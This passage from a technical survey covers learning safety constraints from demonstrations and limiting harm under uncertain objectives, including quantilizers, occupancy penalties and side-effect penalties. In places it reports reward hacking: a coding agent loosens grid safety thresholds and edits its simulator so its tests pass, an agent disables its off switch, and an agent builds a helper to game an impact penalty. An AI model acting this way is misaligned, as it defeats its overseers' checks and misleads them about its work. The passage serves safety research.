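Most other work on changed dynamics is about rewards. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a tight upper bound on how much performance an agent loses when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The bound depends on the distance between the two dynamics. *ConTraIRL* (2026) learns separate representations of the dynamics and the goal, so it can handle combinations of the two that are absent from the demonstrations, provided that each part occurs in some of them.

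Another approach is to choose the demonstrations more carefully. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start with demonstrations under each of the available dynamics, then ask for more under whichever dynamics would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove a guarantee for transfer to any dynamics, which improves with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. A version for constraints might ask for demonstrations from the sports car, because its shorter stopping distance reveals more about where the tree is.

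*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) addresses the sports car's excessive caution. It considers skilled demonstrators whose controls force them to take inefficient routes. Its method estimates how close each state is to the goal and extends these estimates to states that nobody demonstrated, so the robot can find faster routes. This makes sense when the controls are the only reason for the slow route. But a driver may also go slowly because people are nearby, and the demonstrations can look the same in both cases.

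## Extra data that narrows the set of possible constraints

The most useful data for inferring constraints come from situations where the competing explanations predict different behaviour. For example, if a driver goes slowly, a few trips with better controls could show whether the reason is clumsy controls or people nearby.

### Several tasks under one constraint

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the problem of learning one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. Suppose an expert wants the shortest path from a start to a goal. Any path shorter than the expert's that the robot could physically follow must break an unknown constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. The method samples many such shorter paths, divides the space into cells, and labels the cells so that every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every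 sampled path contains at least one unsafe cell.

If the expert avoids a shortcut through cells 1, 2 and 3, any of those cells could be the unsafe one. But if demonstrations of two other tasks pass through cells 1 and 3, cell 2 must be unsafe. The method can therefore identify cells that are guaranteed to be forbidden. The expert doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the error has a known bound. If a demonstrated path of 105 metres is at most 5% longer than the best permitted one, every path shorter than 100 metres must be unsafe. Paths between 100 and 105 metres could be safe or unsafe.

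Sampling evenly from all the better paths is hard for a robot with many joints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use a game instead, in which one player chooses a policy and the other a cost function:

1. Start with any candidate cost function.
2. The policy player finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost is no higher than the expert's, using an adjustable multiplier λ.
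3. The constraint player looks at all the policies found so far and chooses the cost function that makes them, on average, as expensive as possible compared with the expert.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the cost function that does best on validation data.

Suppose the first cost function in the warehouse is zero everywhere. The policy player takes route A, which has the highest reward, and the constraint player then assigns A a high cost. The next policy takes B, so the next cost function assigns high costs to both A and B. The third policy takes C, as the driver does. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the cost functions gives a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and has a true cost at most slightly above the expert's. The guarantee requires the true cost function to be among the candidates and covers only the task that the expert demonstrated.

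An entropy bonus makes the policy player take every route occasionally, so this method also tends to forbid everything the driver avoided, including harmless routes such as route E, through an empty storage hall.

In the multi-task version, the reward differs between tasks but the dynamics and the constraint stay the same. The algorithm trains one policy per task and considers only cost functions under which every expert stays within the limit. If the driver's second job is to collect pallets from the storage hall, the trips through E rule out any cost function that forbids E. A third job might raise the reward for the canteen route, D, above that for C. If the driver still takes C, D must carry a cost. New tasks therefore help when the expert enters places that earlier demonstrations left untested, and when the expert gives up reward to avoid others.

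Identifying the cost function completely could take many tasks. The function has one value for each state-action pair, and Kim and colleagues show that the same number of experts can determine it up to scale. The cost limit must constrain each expert's behaviour, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. A 7 × 7 grid with four moves would need 196 experts. Even then, in a discounted problem, the data can't distinguish the true cost function from versions altered by potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour whatever the reward. Only demonstrations under different dynamics could distinguish them.

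Kim and colleagues don't think it is realistic to aim to recover constraints exactly. In their simulated control tasks, the method recovered some true constraints when they restricted the candidates to a simple family. With neural networks, it still matched the expert's safety and reward. By using several tasks, the method also identified constraints that would be hard to learn from one.

### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

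The available tasks may all miss the same part of the forbidden region. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, therefore choose where each new demonstration starts and ends. They represent the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is narrow near the data and wide far away from them. Each round has five steps:

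1. Find the points where the existing demonstrations press against the boundary of the forbidden region, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
2. Draw several plausible constraints from the Gaussian process.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest path between them would probably run up against the boundary at that point.
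5. Ask the expert to demonstrate the trip, and add it to the data.

An expert who takes a detour reveals an edge of the obstacle, while one who goes straight across shows that the way is clear.

In simulations of a wheeled robot with three obstacle shapes, the method misclassified between 0% and 0.44% of test points, compared with between 0.88% and 5.08% using random starts and goals. For a simulated quadcopter, the error was 0.81%, compared with 5.77% using random starts and goals. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a real robot arm, but they give no error rates because the arm's seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

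The method must be given the demonstrator's objective, which in these experiments was to keep the path short, and the variables the constraint depends on. A map of forbidden positions, for example, can't represent a harm that depends on speed. Most starts and goals must have at least a 55% estimated chance of being safe, but for some starts the threshold is only 30%. An unsafe start is harmless in a simulator, but a human expert might have to refuse to begin from one.

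An agent can also collect data by exploring. Yue and colleagues (2024) analysed a setting where the agent doesn't know the dynamics and sees the expert's choice only in states it visits. They bound the error in the inferred cost of each state-action pair, and this bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N visits. Their first algorithm, BEAR, uses the bound as a reward, so the agent seeks out state-action pairs whose inferred cost is least certain. Their second, PCSE, considers only policies that might still be optimal, to reduce wasted exploration.

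With S states, A actions and a target error of ε in long-run cost, BEAR needs at most about this many samples, ignoring constants and logarithms:

σ²SA / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. The factor σ grows as 1/(1 − γ)² and also becomes large when some reward advantage is close to zero. For a 7 × 7 grid with four moves, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs of up to 1, a smallest advantage of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 24 trillion samples. The bound shows how the difficulty scales but is no guide to how much data to collect. PCSE's bound is the same or lower, depending partly on how tight the limit is and how much more the forbidden actions cost.

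In four grid worlds, PCSE needed fewer samples than five other exploration strategies. But exploration only reduces uncertainty about the dynamics and the expert's policy. Every cost function in the feasible cost set still fits the expert's behavior, however long the agent explores.

### What an optimal path implies

Exploring before the constraint is clear can itself cause harm. Another approach gets more information out of safe demonstrations by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem satisfies under mild assumptions:

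- The solution doesn't break any constraint.
- A constraint can push the solution only towards the permitted side.
- A constraint that the solution doesn't touch doesn't push at all.
- The pull of the reward and the push of the constraints, including the dynamics, cancel out exactly.

Suppose a robot chooses how far to drive, x, and its reward is 6x − x², which is highest at x = 3. If the expert stops at 2, the reward still has a slope of 6 − 2 × 2 = 2, so driving slightly further would earn more. A constraint with its boundary at 2 must therefore offset that slope. If the expert stops at 3, the slope is zero, so there could be a constraint with its boundary at 3.1 or no constraint at all.

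Zhang and colleagues first applied these conditions to constraints whose form was known, such as a wall at an unknown position. They used one demonstration per robot and a dynamics model learned from it. The true boundary was at −3 for both HalfCheetah and Ant. They estimated it at −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant.

They compared these results with those of ICSDICE, an offline method, which learns from fixed recordings without acting. ICSDICE uses one set of recordings from the expert and another from policies that may break the constraint, and looks in the second set for behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's. It estimated the boundary at −1.23 on HalfCheetah and −3.99 on the Ant. The two errors on the Ant are about the same size, but a boundary at −2.05 forbids some safe positions, whereas one at −3.99 permits almost a full unit of the forbidden region.

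### Imagined alternatives instead of unsafe recordings

When the form of the constraint is unknown, the KKT conditions aren't enough, because they apply only along the expert's path. Zhang and colleagues' main method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), therefore adds the imagined higher-reward paths described earlier. It generates candidates by randomly changing the actions in 24-step pieces of the demonstrations, then keeps those that score higher than the expert's own actions. A path's score is its predicted reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come, since a short-term gain might lead to lower reward later.

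Zhang and colleagues prove that such an alternative must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. Neither condition holds in practice, so they checked the selected alternatives against the true constraints of five simulated robots. Between 92% and 100% of the alternatives contained at least one forbidden state. On HalfCheetah, none was in a forbidden state after one step, but 83% were by the last step. The HalfCheetah constraint concerns position, which takes time to change, so a one-step comparison would have missed these violations.

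Using both sources of evidence reduces the errors that each produces alone. A network trained only on the imagined alternatives rejected every transition in a test set of mixed behaviour, on all five robots. One trained only on the KKT conditions accepted too many transitions on four of the five. A network trained on both accepted a share much closer to the true share of acceptable transitions.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions, which is the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. They then trained agents under each inferred constraint on the five robots and counted the steps that broke the true constraint, out of 1,000:

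| Robot and constraint | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Violations fell by between 35% and 97%, although the HalfCheetah and Walker agents still broke the constraint often. CF-KKT also inferred these constraints from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE used those plus 200,000 from the second set. However, both methods trained their final agents on the mixed recordings, after filtering them with the inferred constraint. CF-KKT therefore doesn't need unsafe data to infer the constraint, but these experiments don't show that the whole process can do without it.

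The method is sensitive to errors in the reward because the KKT conditions depend on the reward's slope. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward on HalfCheetah with a network trained to predict its values, violations rose to 133.5 steps per 1,000. Training the network to match both the values and the slopes reduced violations to 51.1, about the same as with the true reward. Matching the slopes required access to the true reward, which designers who need to learn a reward wouldn't have.

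### What a partner's behaviour adds

If another agent has to work around a constraint, its behaviour is also evidence about that constraint. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two simulated robots that carry an object together, one of which has a hidden physical limit, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. Although this constraint is a physical limit rather than a prohibition, it raises the familiar ambiguity that an unused movement may be impossible or merely unnecessary. A skilled partner can also hide the limit by compensating for it, so that the object still moves as planned.

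The compensation also provides evidence about the limit. For each candidate limit, the method predicts how both robots would act, assuming that each usually but not always chooses good actions, and compares these predictions with the recorded actions. A limit scores highly if it explains both why one robot kept its arm low and why the other took a wide path around it.

Ye and colleagues tested three settings with between 172 and 2,665 candidate constraints, and measured error as the share of the constraint's components that the method got wrong. In the hardest setting, which used two robot arms on moving bases, the error fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight. Using only the constrained robot's actions, it fell from 0.201 to 0.042. The partner's actions therefore added little with one demonstration but much more with eight. In the simplest setting, where two agents carried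 a rod, the partner's actions helped most with one or two demonstrations. With eight, the constrained agent's actions alone were enough to identify the constraint perfectly.

A new helper then worked with the same limited robot on tasks with obstacles. In the hardest setting, the new helper succeeded in 63.0% of trials, compared with 70.4% for a helper given the true limit and 25.9% for one that did not account for it. Copying the demonstrated movements never worked on the new tasks.

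The method is given the goals, the dynamics and the rule by which the robots choose their actions, and its list of candidate limits includes the true one. In a warehouse, people stepping back when a robot approaches might be similar evidence of harm, but someone would first have to include that harm among the candidates and predict how people would react to it.

### Reporting the remaining doubt

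When several constraints still fit, a method can estimate how plausible each one is instead of choosing one. Bayesian inference multiplies each constraint's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that constraint, then rescales the results to add up to 1 to get the posterior probabilities.

In the earlier example with three paths, the expert always takes the second. The four possible constraints forbid nothing, only the first path, only the third, or both. If all four are equally likely at the start, the probability that the third path is forbidden is 57% after one demonstration, 83% after five and 99.8% after twenty. The greedy algorithm's threshold test does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

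The prior matters when data are scarce. If the third path initially has only a 1% chance of being forbidden, and the first still has a 50% chance, five demonstrations raise the third path's probability to only about 5%. The same five trips can therefore lead to a probability of 83% or 5%, depending on what the designers believed beforehand.

Earlier Bayesian ICRL methods usually gave the agent the average of the posterior, which leaves out the posterior's uncertainty. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces CA-ICRL, which lets the user choose a confidence level. CA-ICRL treats the feasibility of a trajectory as the share of people who would judge it safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and produces a Beta distribution over this share. At a 90% confidence level, the agent uses the value that the true share has a 90% chance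 of exceeding.

For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1 has an average of 0.8. At 70% confidence the agent would use 0.74, and at 90% it would use 0.56, so a more cautious user gets a stricter constraint. Extra supporting demonstrations might change the parameters to 19 and 1, which raises the value at 90% confidence to 0.89 and lets the agent do more at the same confidence level.

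Users can check whether they have enough demonstrations by choosing a confidence level and the reward they need, then training an agent. If the agent earns too little reward, they can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence level. In tests on the Walker at levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, higher confidence led to fewer violations but less reward. Levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two across the simulated robots.

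A confidence level of 70% is supposed to mean that the inferred constraint has at least a 70% chance of being as strict as the true one. The experiments tested whether fewer than 30% of runs broke the true constraint, which was the case on every simulated robot except the pendulum. But the share of runs with violations doesn't measure the chance that the inferred constraint is strict enough, because a constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to a violation in every run or in none. According to the paper, the method can't guarantee that the agent will respect the true constraint. The method also assumes that the experts never make mistakes.

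### Harms that no task made tempting

Posterior probabilities can at least show where the demonstrations provide little evidence. If the reward for the canteen route, D, is 10 lower than C's, someone who starts out 50% sure that D is forbidden should be only 50.1% sure after 100 trips that avoid it. A probability that has barely moved from the prior suggests that the designers need other evidence. CA-ICRL might forbid D at a high confidence level because D differs from the demonstrated routes, but it might also forbid the harmless storage hall for the same reason.

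The KKT conditions, imagined alternatives and exploration can't reveal the danger in D, because the driver would choose C whether D was dangerous or not.

Demonstrations of new tasks are more promising, because designers can create the temptation. They could raise the reward for D above C's and see whether the driver still refuses to take D. They don't need to suspect the canteen beforehand, because they could repeat the test for every part of the building. But new rewards don't help with options the driver lacks, such as switching off the collision sensor, or with harms the driver doesn't know about, such as the broken parcels on the ramp. The test can also cause harm, because a driver who doesn't expect to meet anyone in the canteen might accept the higher reward and hit someone.

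## Limiting harm when the cost function stays uncertain

Some doubt about the cost function usually remains, however much data designers collect. They can still limit harm by relying on something else, such as a record of past behaviour that turned out well. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the cost function can cover harms that nobody has thought of, but it usually requires the agent to give up some reward.

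### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under behaviour that people already trust, such as the past choices of experienced drivers. The quantilizer ranks actions by a score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that part at random. With q = 0.1, it picks a random trip from the best-scoring tenth of the drivers' trips. With q = 1, it imitates the drivers, and as q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the best-scoring action they ever take. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, describes the kind of failure quantilizers address, in which a system maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

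Let P(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions it keeps by 1/q and never takes the others. (If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to P.) No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm h that is never negative:

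expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base

If the base's expected harm is 0.001 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01. This bound doesn't depend on the score used to rank actions, so it holds whether the designers use r, r − λc or something badly wrong.

Suppose the warehouse's drivers took route C on 95% of their past trips, A on 3% and B on 2%. Ranking the routes by reward gives:

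| Policy | A | B | C | Reward | True harm | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 3% | 2% | 95% | 5.23 | 0.07 | – |
| q = 0.5 | 6% | 4% | 90% | 5.46 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| q = 0.1 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 7.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| q = 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

Harm reaches the bound in two rows because the most rewarding trips are also the harmful ones. Even so, harm is much lower with q = 0.1 than it was with the cost limit of 0.1 in the original three-route example, where harm was 1.9 and reward 9.1.

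No other method can offer the same protection as the quantilizer and a higher expected score. To keep every possible harm within 1/q times its level under the base, a method must not raise any action's probability by more than that factor, because the harm might come from that action alone. The quantilizer raises the probability of the best-scoring actions by exactly that factor. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates a version of this result and examines where it fails.

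A quantilizer's guarantee can fail if benefits are subtracted from the base's expected harm. Suppose 90% of the base's actions each bring a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% each do 9 units of hidden harm, so the base breaks even on average. If the harmful actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does 9 units of harm every time. Carey proves that a weaker guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a known maximum. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base has a guarantee. Designers therefore need to know the base's expected harm before subtracting any benefits.

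Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned forwards. An agent that maximised this score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximising agents in all three games. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but these were neural networks trained on between 380 and 3,835 recordings.

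Long tasks weaken the bound if the quantilizer chooses each step separately. Suppose a shelf collapses only if the robot pulls it three times in a row, and drivers pull it on 1% of steps, independently each time. Three pulls in a row have a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might pull on 10% of steps, which raises the probability to one in a thousand, a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps restores the factor of 10, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

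A similar bound applies to Chittepu and colleagues' method, which samples several responses from a language model and chooses one. With N samples, the chance of choosing any given response is at most N times its original probability. Expected harm is therefore at most N times the original model's, even if the cost model badly underestimates the harm of some responses.

All of this depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. The pick is probably fine, even though nobody has inspected each apple. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and for new tasks there may be no good answer. For example, drivers' records don't show how to run a warehouse that no person has run.

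### Staying close over a whole task

An agent can also drift away from trusted behaviour through many small changes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from simulated diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward favours spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the base policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

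They therefore penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which records the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, which takes the ratio of the new occupancy to the base policy's, averages it over the new policy's states and actions, and subtracts 1. The KL divergence, the usual penalty for language models, averages the logarithm of this ratio. A state that becomes 100 times as common enters the KL average as 4.6 and the χ² average as 99.

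Their guarantee requires the proxy to have a positive correlation, corr, with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. If the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, then:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/corr) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − corr²) χ²))

The proxy gain and the true gain are both measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If reaching the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

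The algebra behind this theorem also bounds harm. If σ is the standard deviation of h under the base policy, average harm per step rises by at most σ√χ². Limiting χ² protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. Suppose the base policy does 1 unit of harm in 0.1% of steps, so σ is about 0.032. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² divergence of 9 and an expected harm of at most 0.01 per step. Another policy with the same divergence could make the harmful steps almost a hundred times as common, if it changed little else, which would raise expected harm to 0.096.

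Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty rewards. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
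| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | – |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the base policy in every task. The occupancy penalty prevented this and achieved most of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose tasks, but little of it in the pandemic task. In the chatbot task, the agent gives a single response, so penalizing occupancy is the same as penalizing actions, and a larger reward model served as the "true" reward. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which designers can't do when they don't know the true reward.

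*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found another weakness. A neural network has to estimate how far the occupancy measure has moved, and in some tasks the penalised policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. The guarantee does not cover these states, and the true reward there could be arbitrarily low. Training the network for longer reduced these visits. The network detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but it may have missed some.

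That paper's method trains the agent against the worst reward function among those with an assumed correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case performance, but there is no principled way to choose the correlation when the true reward is unknown. A version that restricts the reward to known features did better when those features were right, but lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

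### Mixing safe demonstrations

Demonstrations can identify a set of safe policies without revealing the cost function. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume that every cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the next car. They summarise each demonstrator by the expected discounted total of each feature. If two demonstrators stay within a cost limit, so does any mixture of their policies, because the mixture's cost is a weighted average of theirs.

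If two safe demonstrators have feature totals of (4, 0) and (0, 4), a policy with totals of (2, 2) is safe under every linear constraint that both satisfy. A policy with totals of (3, 3) may be unsafe, because the true constraint could be that the two totals add up to at most 4, which both demonstrators satisfy. Even a policy with totals of (1, 1) may be unsafe, because the features may measure something good, such as distance from people, and the constraint may require at least 4 units in total.

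The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the demonstrations. The method, CoCoRL, describes the hull with linear constraints and then solves an ordinary CMDP for whatever new reward the designers choose. Lindner and colleagues also prove that this is the largest set of policies anyone can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some constraint is consistent with all the demonstrations but rules out that policy.

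The safety guarantee holds even if the demonstrators are suboptimal and their rewards are unknown, which avoids several problems with ICRL. A driver who takes route C out of habit doesn't create a false constraint on B, because the method stays within what drivers did and doesn't use what they avoided to infer constraints. But every demonstration must be safe, so drivers who unknowingly break parcels on the ramp are as much of a problem here as in ICRL.

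CoCoRL gives up reward by being cautious, especially with few demonstrators. In a simulated road junction, it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the car waited before the junction and earned no reward. The guarantee also needs accurate feature totals. With 10 features, 3 constraints, 200 demonstrators and γ = 0.9, the paper's formula requires about 47,000 recorded trips from each demonstrator to keep the excess cost below 0.1 with 95% confidence.

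CoCoRL's policies were safe in all the main tests. In one, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new task was to go straight. In another, the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. Agents that learned a penalty with IRL usually avoided crashing but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Copying the best demonstrator became unsafe when the other drivers changed.

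The guarantee fails if the harm isn't a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the features are minutes spent driving fast and minutes spent near people. One demonstrator drives fast for 4 minutes in an empty hall, and the other drives slowly near people for 4 minutes. A robot that drives fast near people for 2 minutes has feature totals of (2, 2), which are inside the hull, although neither demonstrator did anything so dangerous. Adding a feature for driving fast near people would exclude this policy, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

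In a small environment, designers can avoid choosing features by counting every state-action pair separately. Any cost function is then a weighted sum of these counts. But the hull would contain only policies that match some mixture of the demonstrators state by state, so the agent could do little more than choose which demonstrators to copy. Coarser features let the agent do new things because they treat some different situations as equivalent, but the guarantee then depends on whether those situations really are equivalent.

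### Stopping before the proxy fails

Another approach accepts a flawed objective but optimises it less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early geometric account of how much optimisation is too much. As in the proof by Skalse and colleagues, each reward function has a direction in the space of occupancy measures. Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is at most θ. Training first moves the occupancy measure straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. Eventually the occupancy measure reaches the boundary of the achievable set and has to move along it, and from then on the true reward may fall.

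If training moves at an angle α to the proxy's direction, the proxy's gain per unit of movement is cos α times its maximum. The true reward could be falling if α + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. So the rule is to stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its maximum. With θ = 30°, training stops when the gain drops below half its maximum.

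In about 30,400 runs on small simulated problems, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as reward might fall under any reward function within the angle, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection. In the three-route example, which is an extreme case, the designers' penalised scores for the routes were 9, 9 and 5, and the right ones were 5, −1 and 5. The angle between these two sets of scores, after subtracting the average of each, is 120°. A robot that starts by choosing routes at random therefore gets worse from the first step of training, and no stopping point helps. The designers would have needed to know about the broken parcels to know that the angle was this large.

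### How much a safe objective must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The designers could patch this failure, but they could not list all the others in advance, which is the difficulty behind the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

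Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(V, v)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. V is the lowest acceptable average true reward. The small number v is the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. KL(V, v) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/p arises because many good outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective must rank enough alternatives.

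With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is tiny compared with the data used to train language models, so the result is alarming only if p or v is far smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is prohibitive, because describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and a safe objective might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on the bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one.

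The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. But real preferences are related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. A second version lets groups of outcomes share a reward, but still treats the groups as unrelated. It also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows its environment, and that nobody can correct its objective later. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as a cost that the robot incurs for the act of switching off its collision sensor.

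Limiting the agent's capability can help under certain assumptions. Goldilocks' law, a result proved under these assumptions, states that for any positive number of bits, however small, there is an objective containing at most that many bits and a level of optimisation that together do better than an agent with no information. (A technical condition requires some uninformed policies to be better than others.) The proof shows that a good combination exists but not how to find it. Suggestions for practice are to keep the agent close to a base policy or stop training early, and to update the objective as people see what the agent does.

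### Penalising side effects

An agent could also avoid changing things unnecessarily, whether or not anyone has called the change harmful. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. At each step it compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

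penalty = average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

Reachability is 1 for a state the agent is already in, falls as the number of steps needed to get there increases, and is 0 for a state it can never reach. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a large penalty even if the designers never mentioned vases. Moving the vase incurs only a small penalty, because the agent can move it back.

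Soon afterwards, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures changes in what the agent could achieve. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and estimates how well the agent could pursue each one after a given action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference, whether a gain or a loss. AUP therefore penalises an agent for disabling its own off switch, which makes it more able to pursue its goals, while relative reachability doesn't because it counts only losses.

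In experiments on small grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues found that the choice of baseline mattered as much as the penalty. In one test, the agent earned reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because a broken vase matched the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, agents tried to stop changes they had not caused, such as a person eating food from a belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on avoided both problems.

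Turner and colleagues found that AUP avoided damage in their own grid worlds even with random auxiliary goals. They later tested it in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. Preserving the ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects, and the agent still completed its task.

Agents can game these penalties too. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a helper that pursues the reward and also restricts the agent, so that the agent's own abilities stay as they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty measures only the agent's abilities, so it stays low however powerful the helper becomes. Building the helper might incur a penalty, but only briefly. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of an AI that builds a separate machine to hand out drugs.

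Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment also removes a useful incentive to undo earlier side effects. A robot that opens a door to the street incurs the penalty once and has no further reason to close the door behind it. The comparison works only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

Some harms incur no penalty, such as a collision that bruises someone but leaves the robot able to do everything it could do before. The broken parcels count only if the robot's description of the world includes their contents. Both penalties also apply to changes people want, such as delivering a parcel, so a strong penalty can leave the robot doing nothing.

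### What replaces the cost function

Each method replaces trust in the cost function with trust in something else. The canteen route, which an inferred constraint left open because the drivers were never tempted to take it, makes a useful test:

| Method | What the designers must trust | Does it keep the robot out of the canteen? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying near a base policy | The base policy does little harm | Yes, if the drivers never went there and the method excludes everything they never did |
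| Mixing safe demonstrations | Every demonstration is safe, and harm is a weighted sum of the features | Only if the features distinguish the canteen from places the drivers went |
| Optimising less | The assumed error in the objective is large enough | Only if training stops before the robot prefers the canteen |
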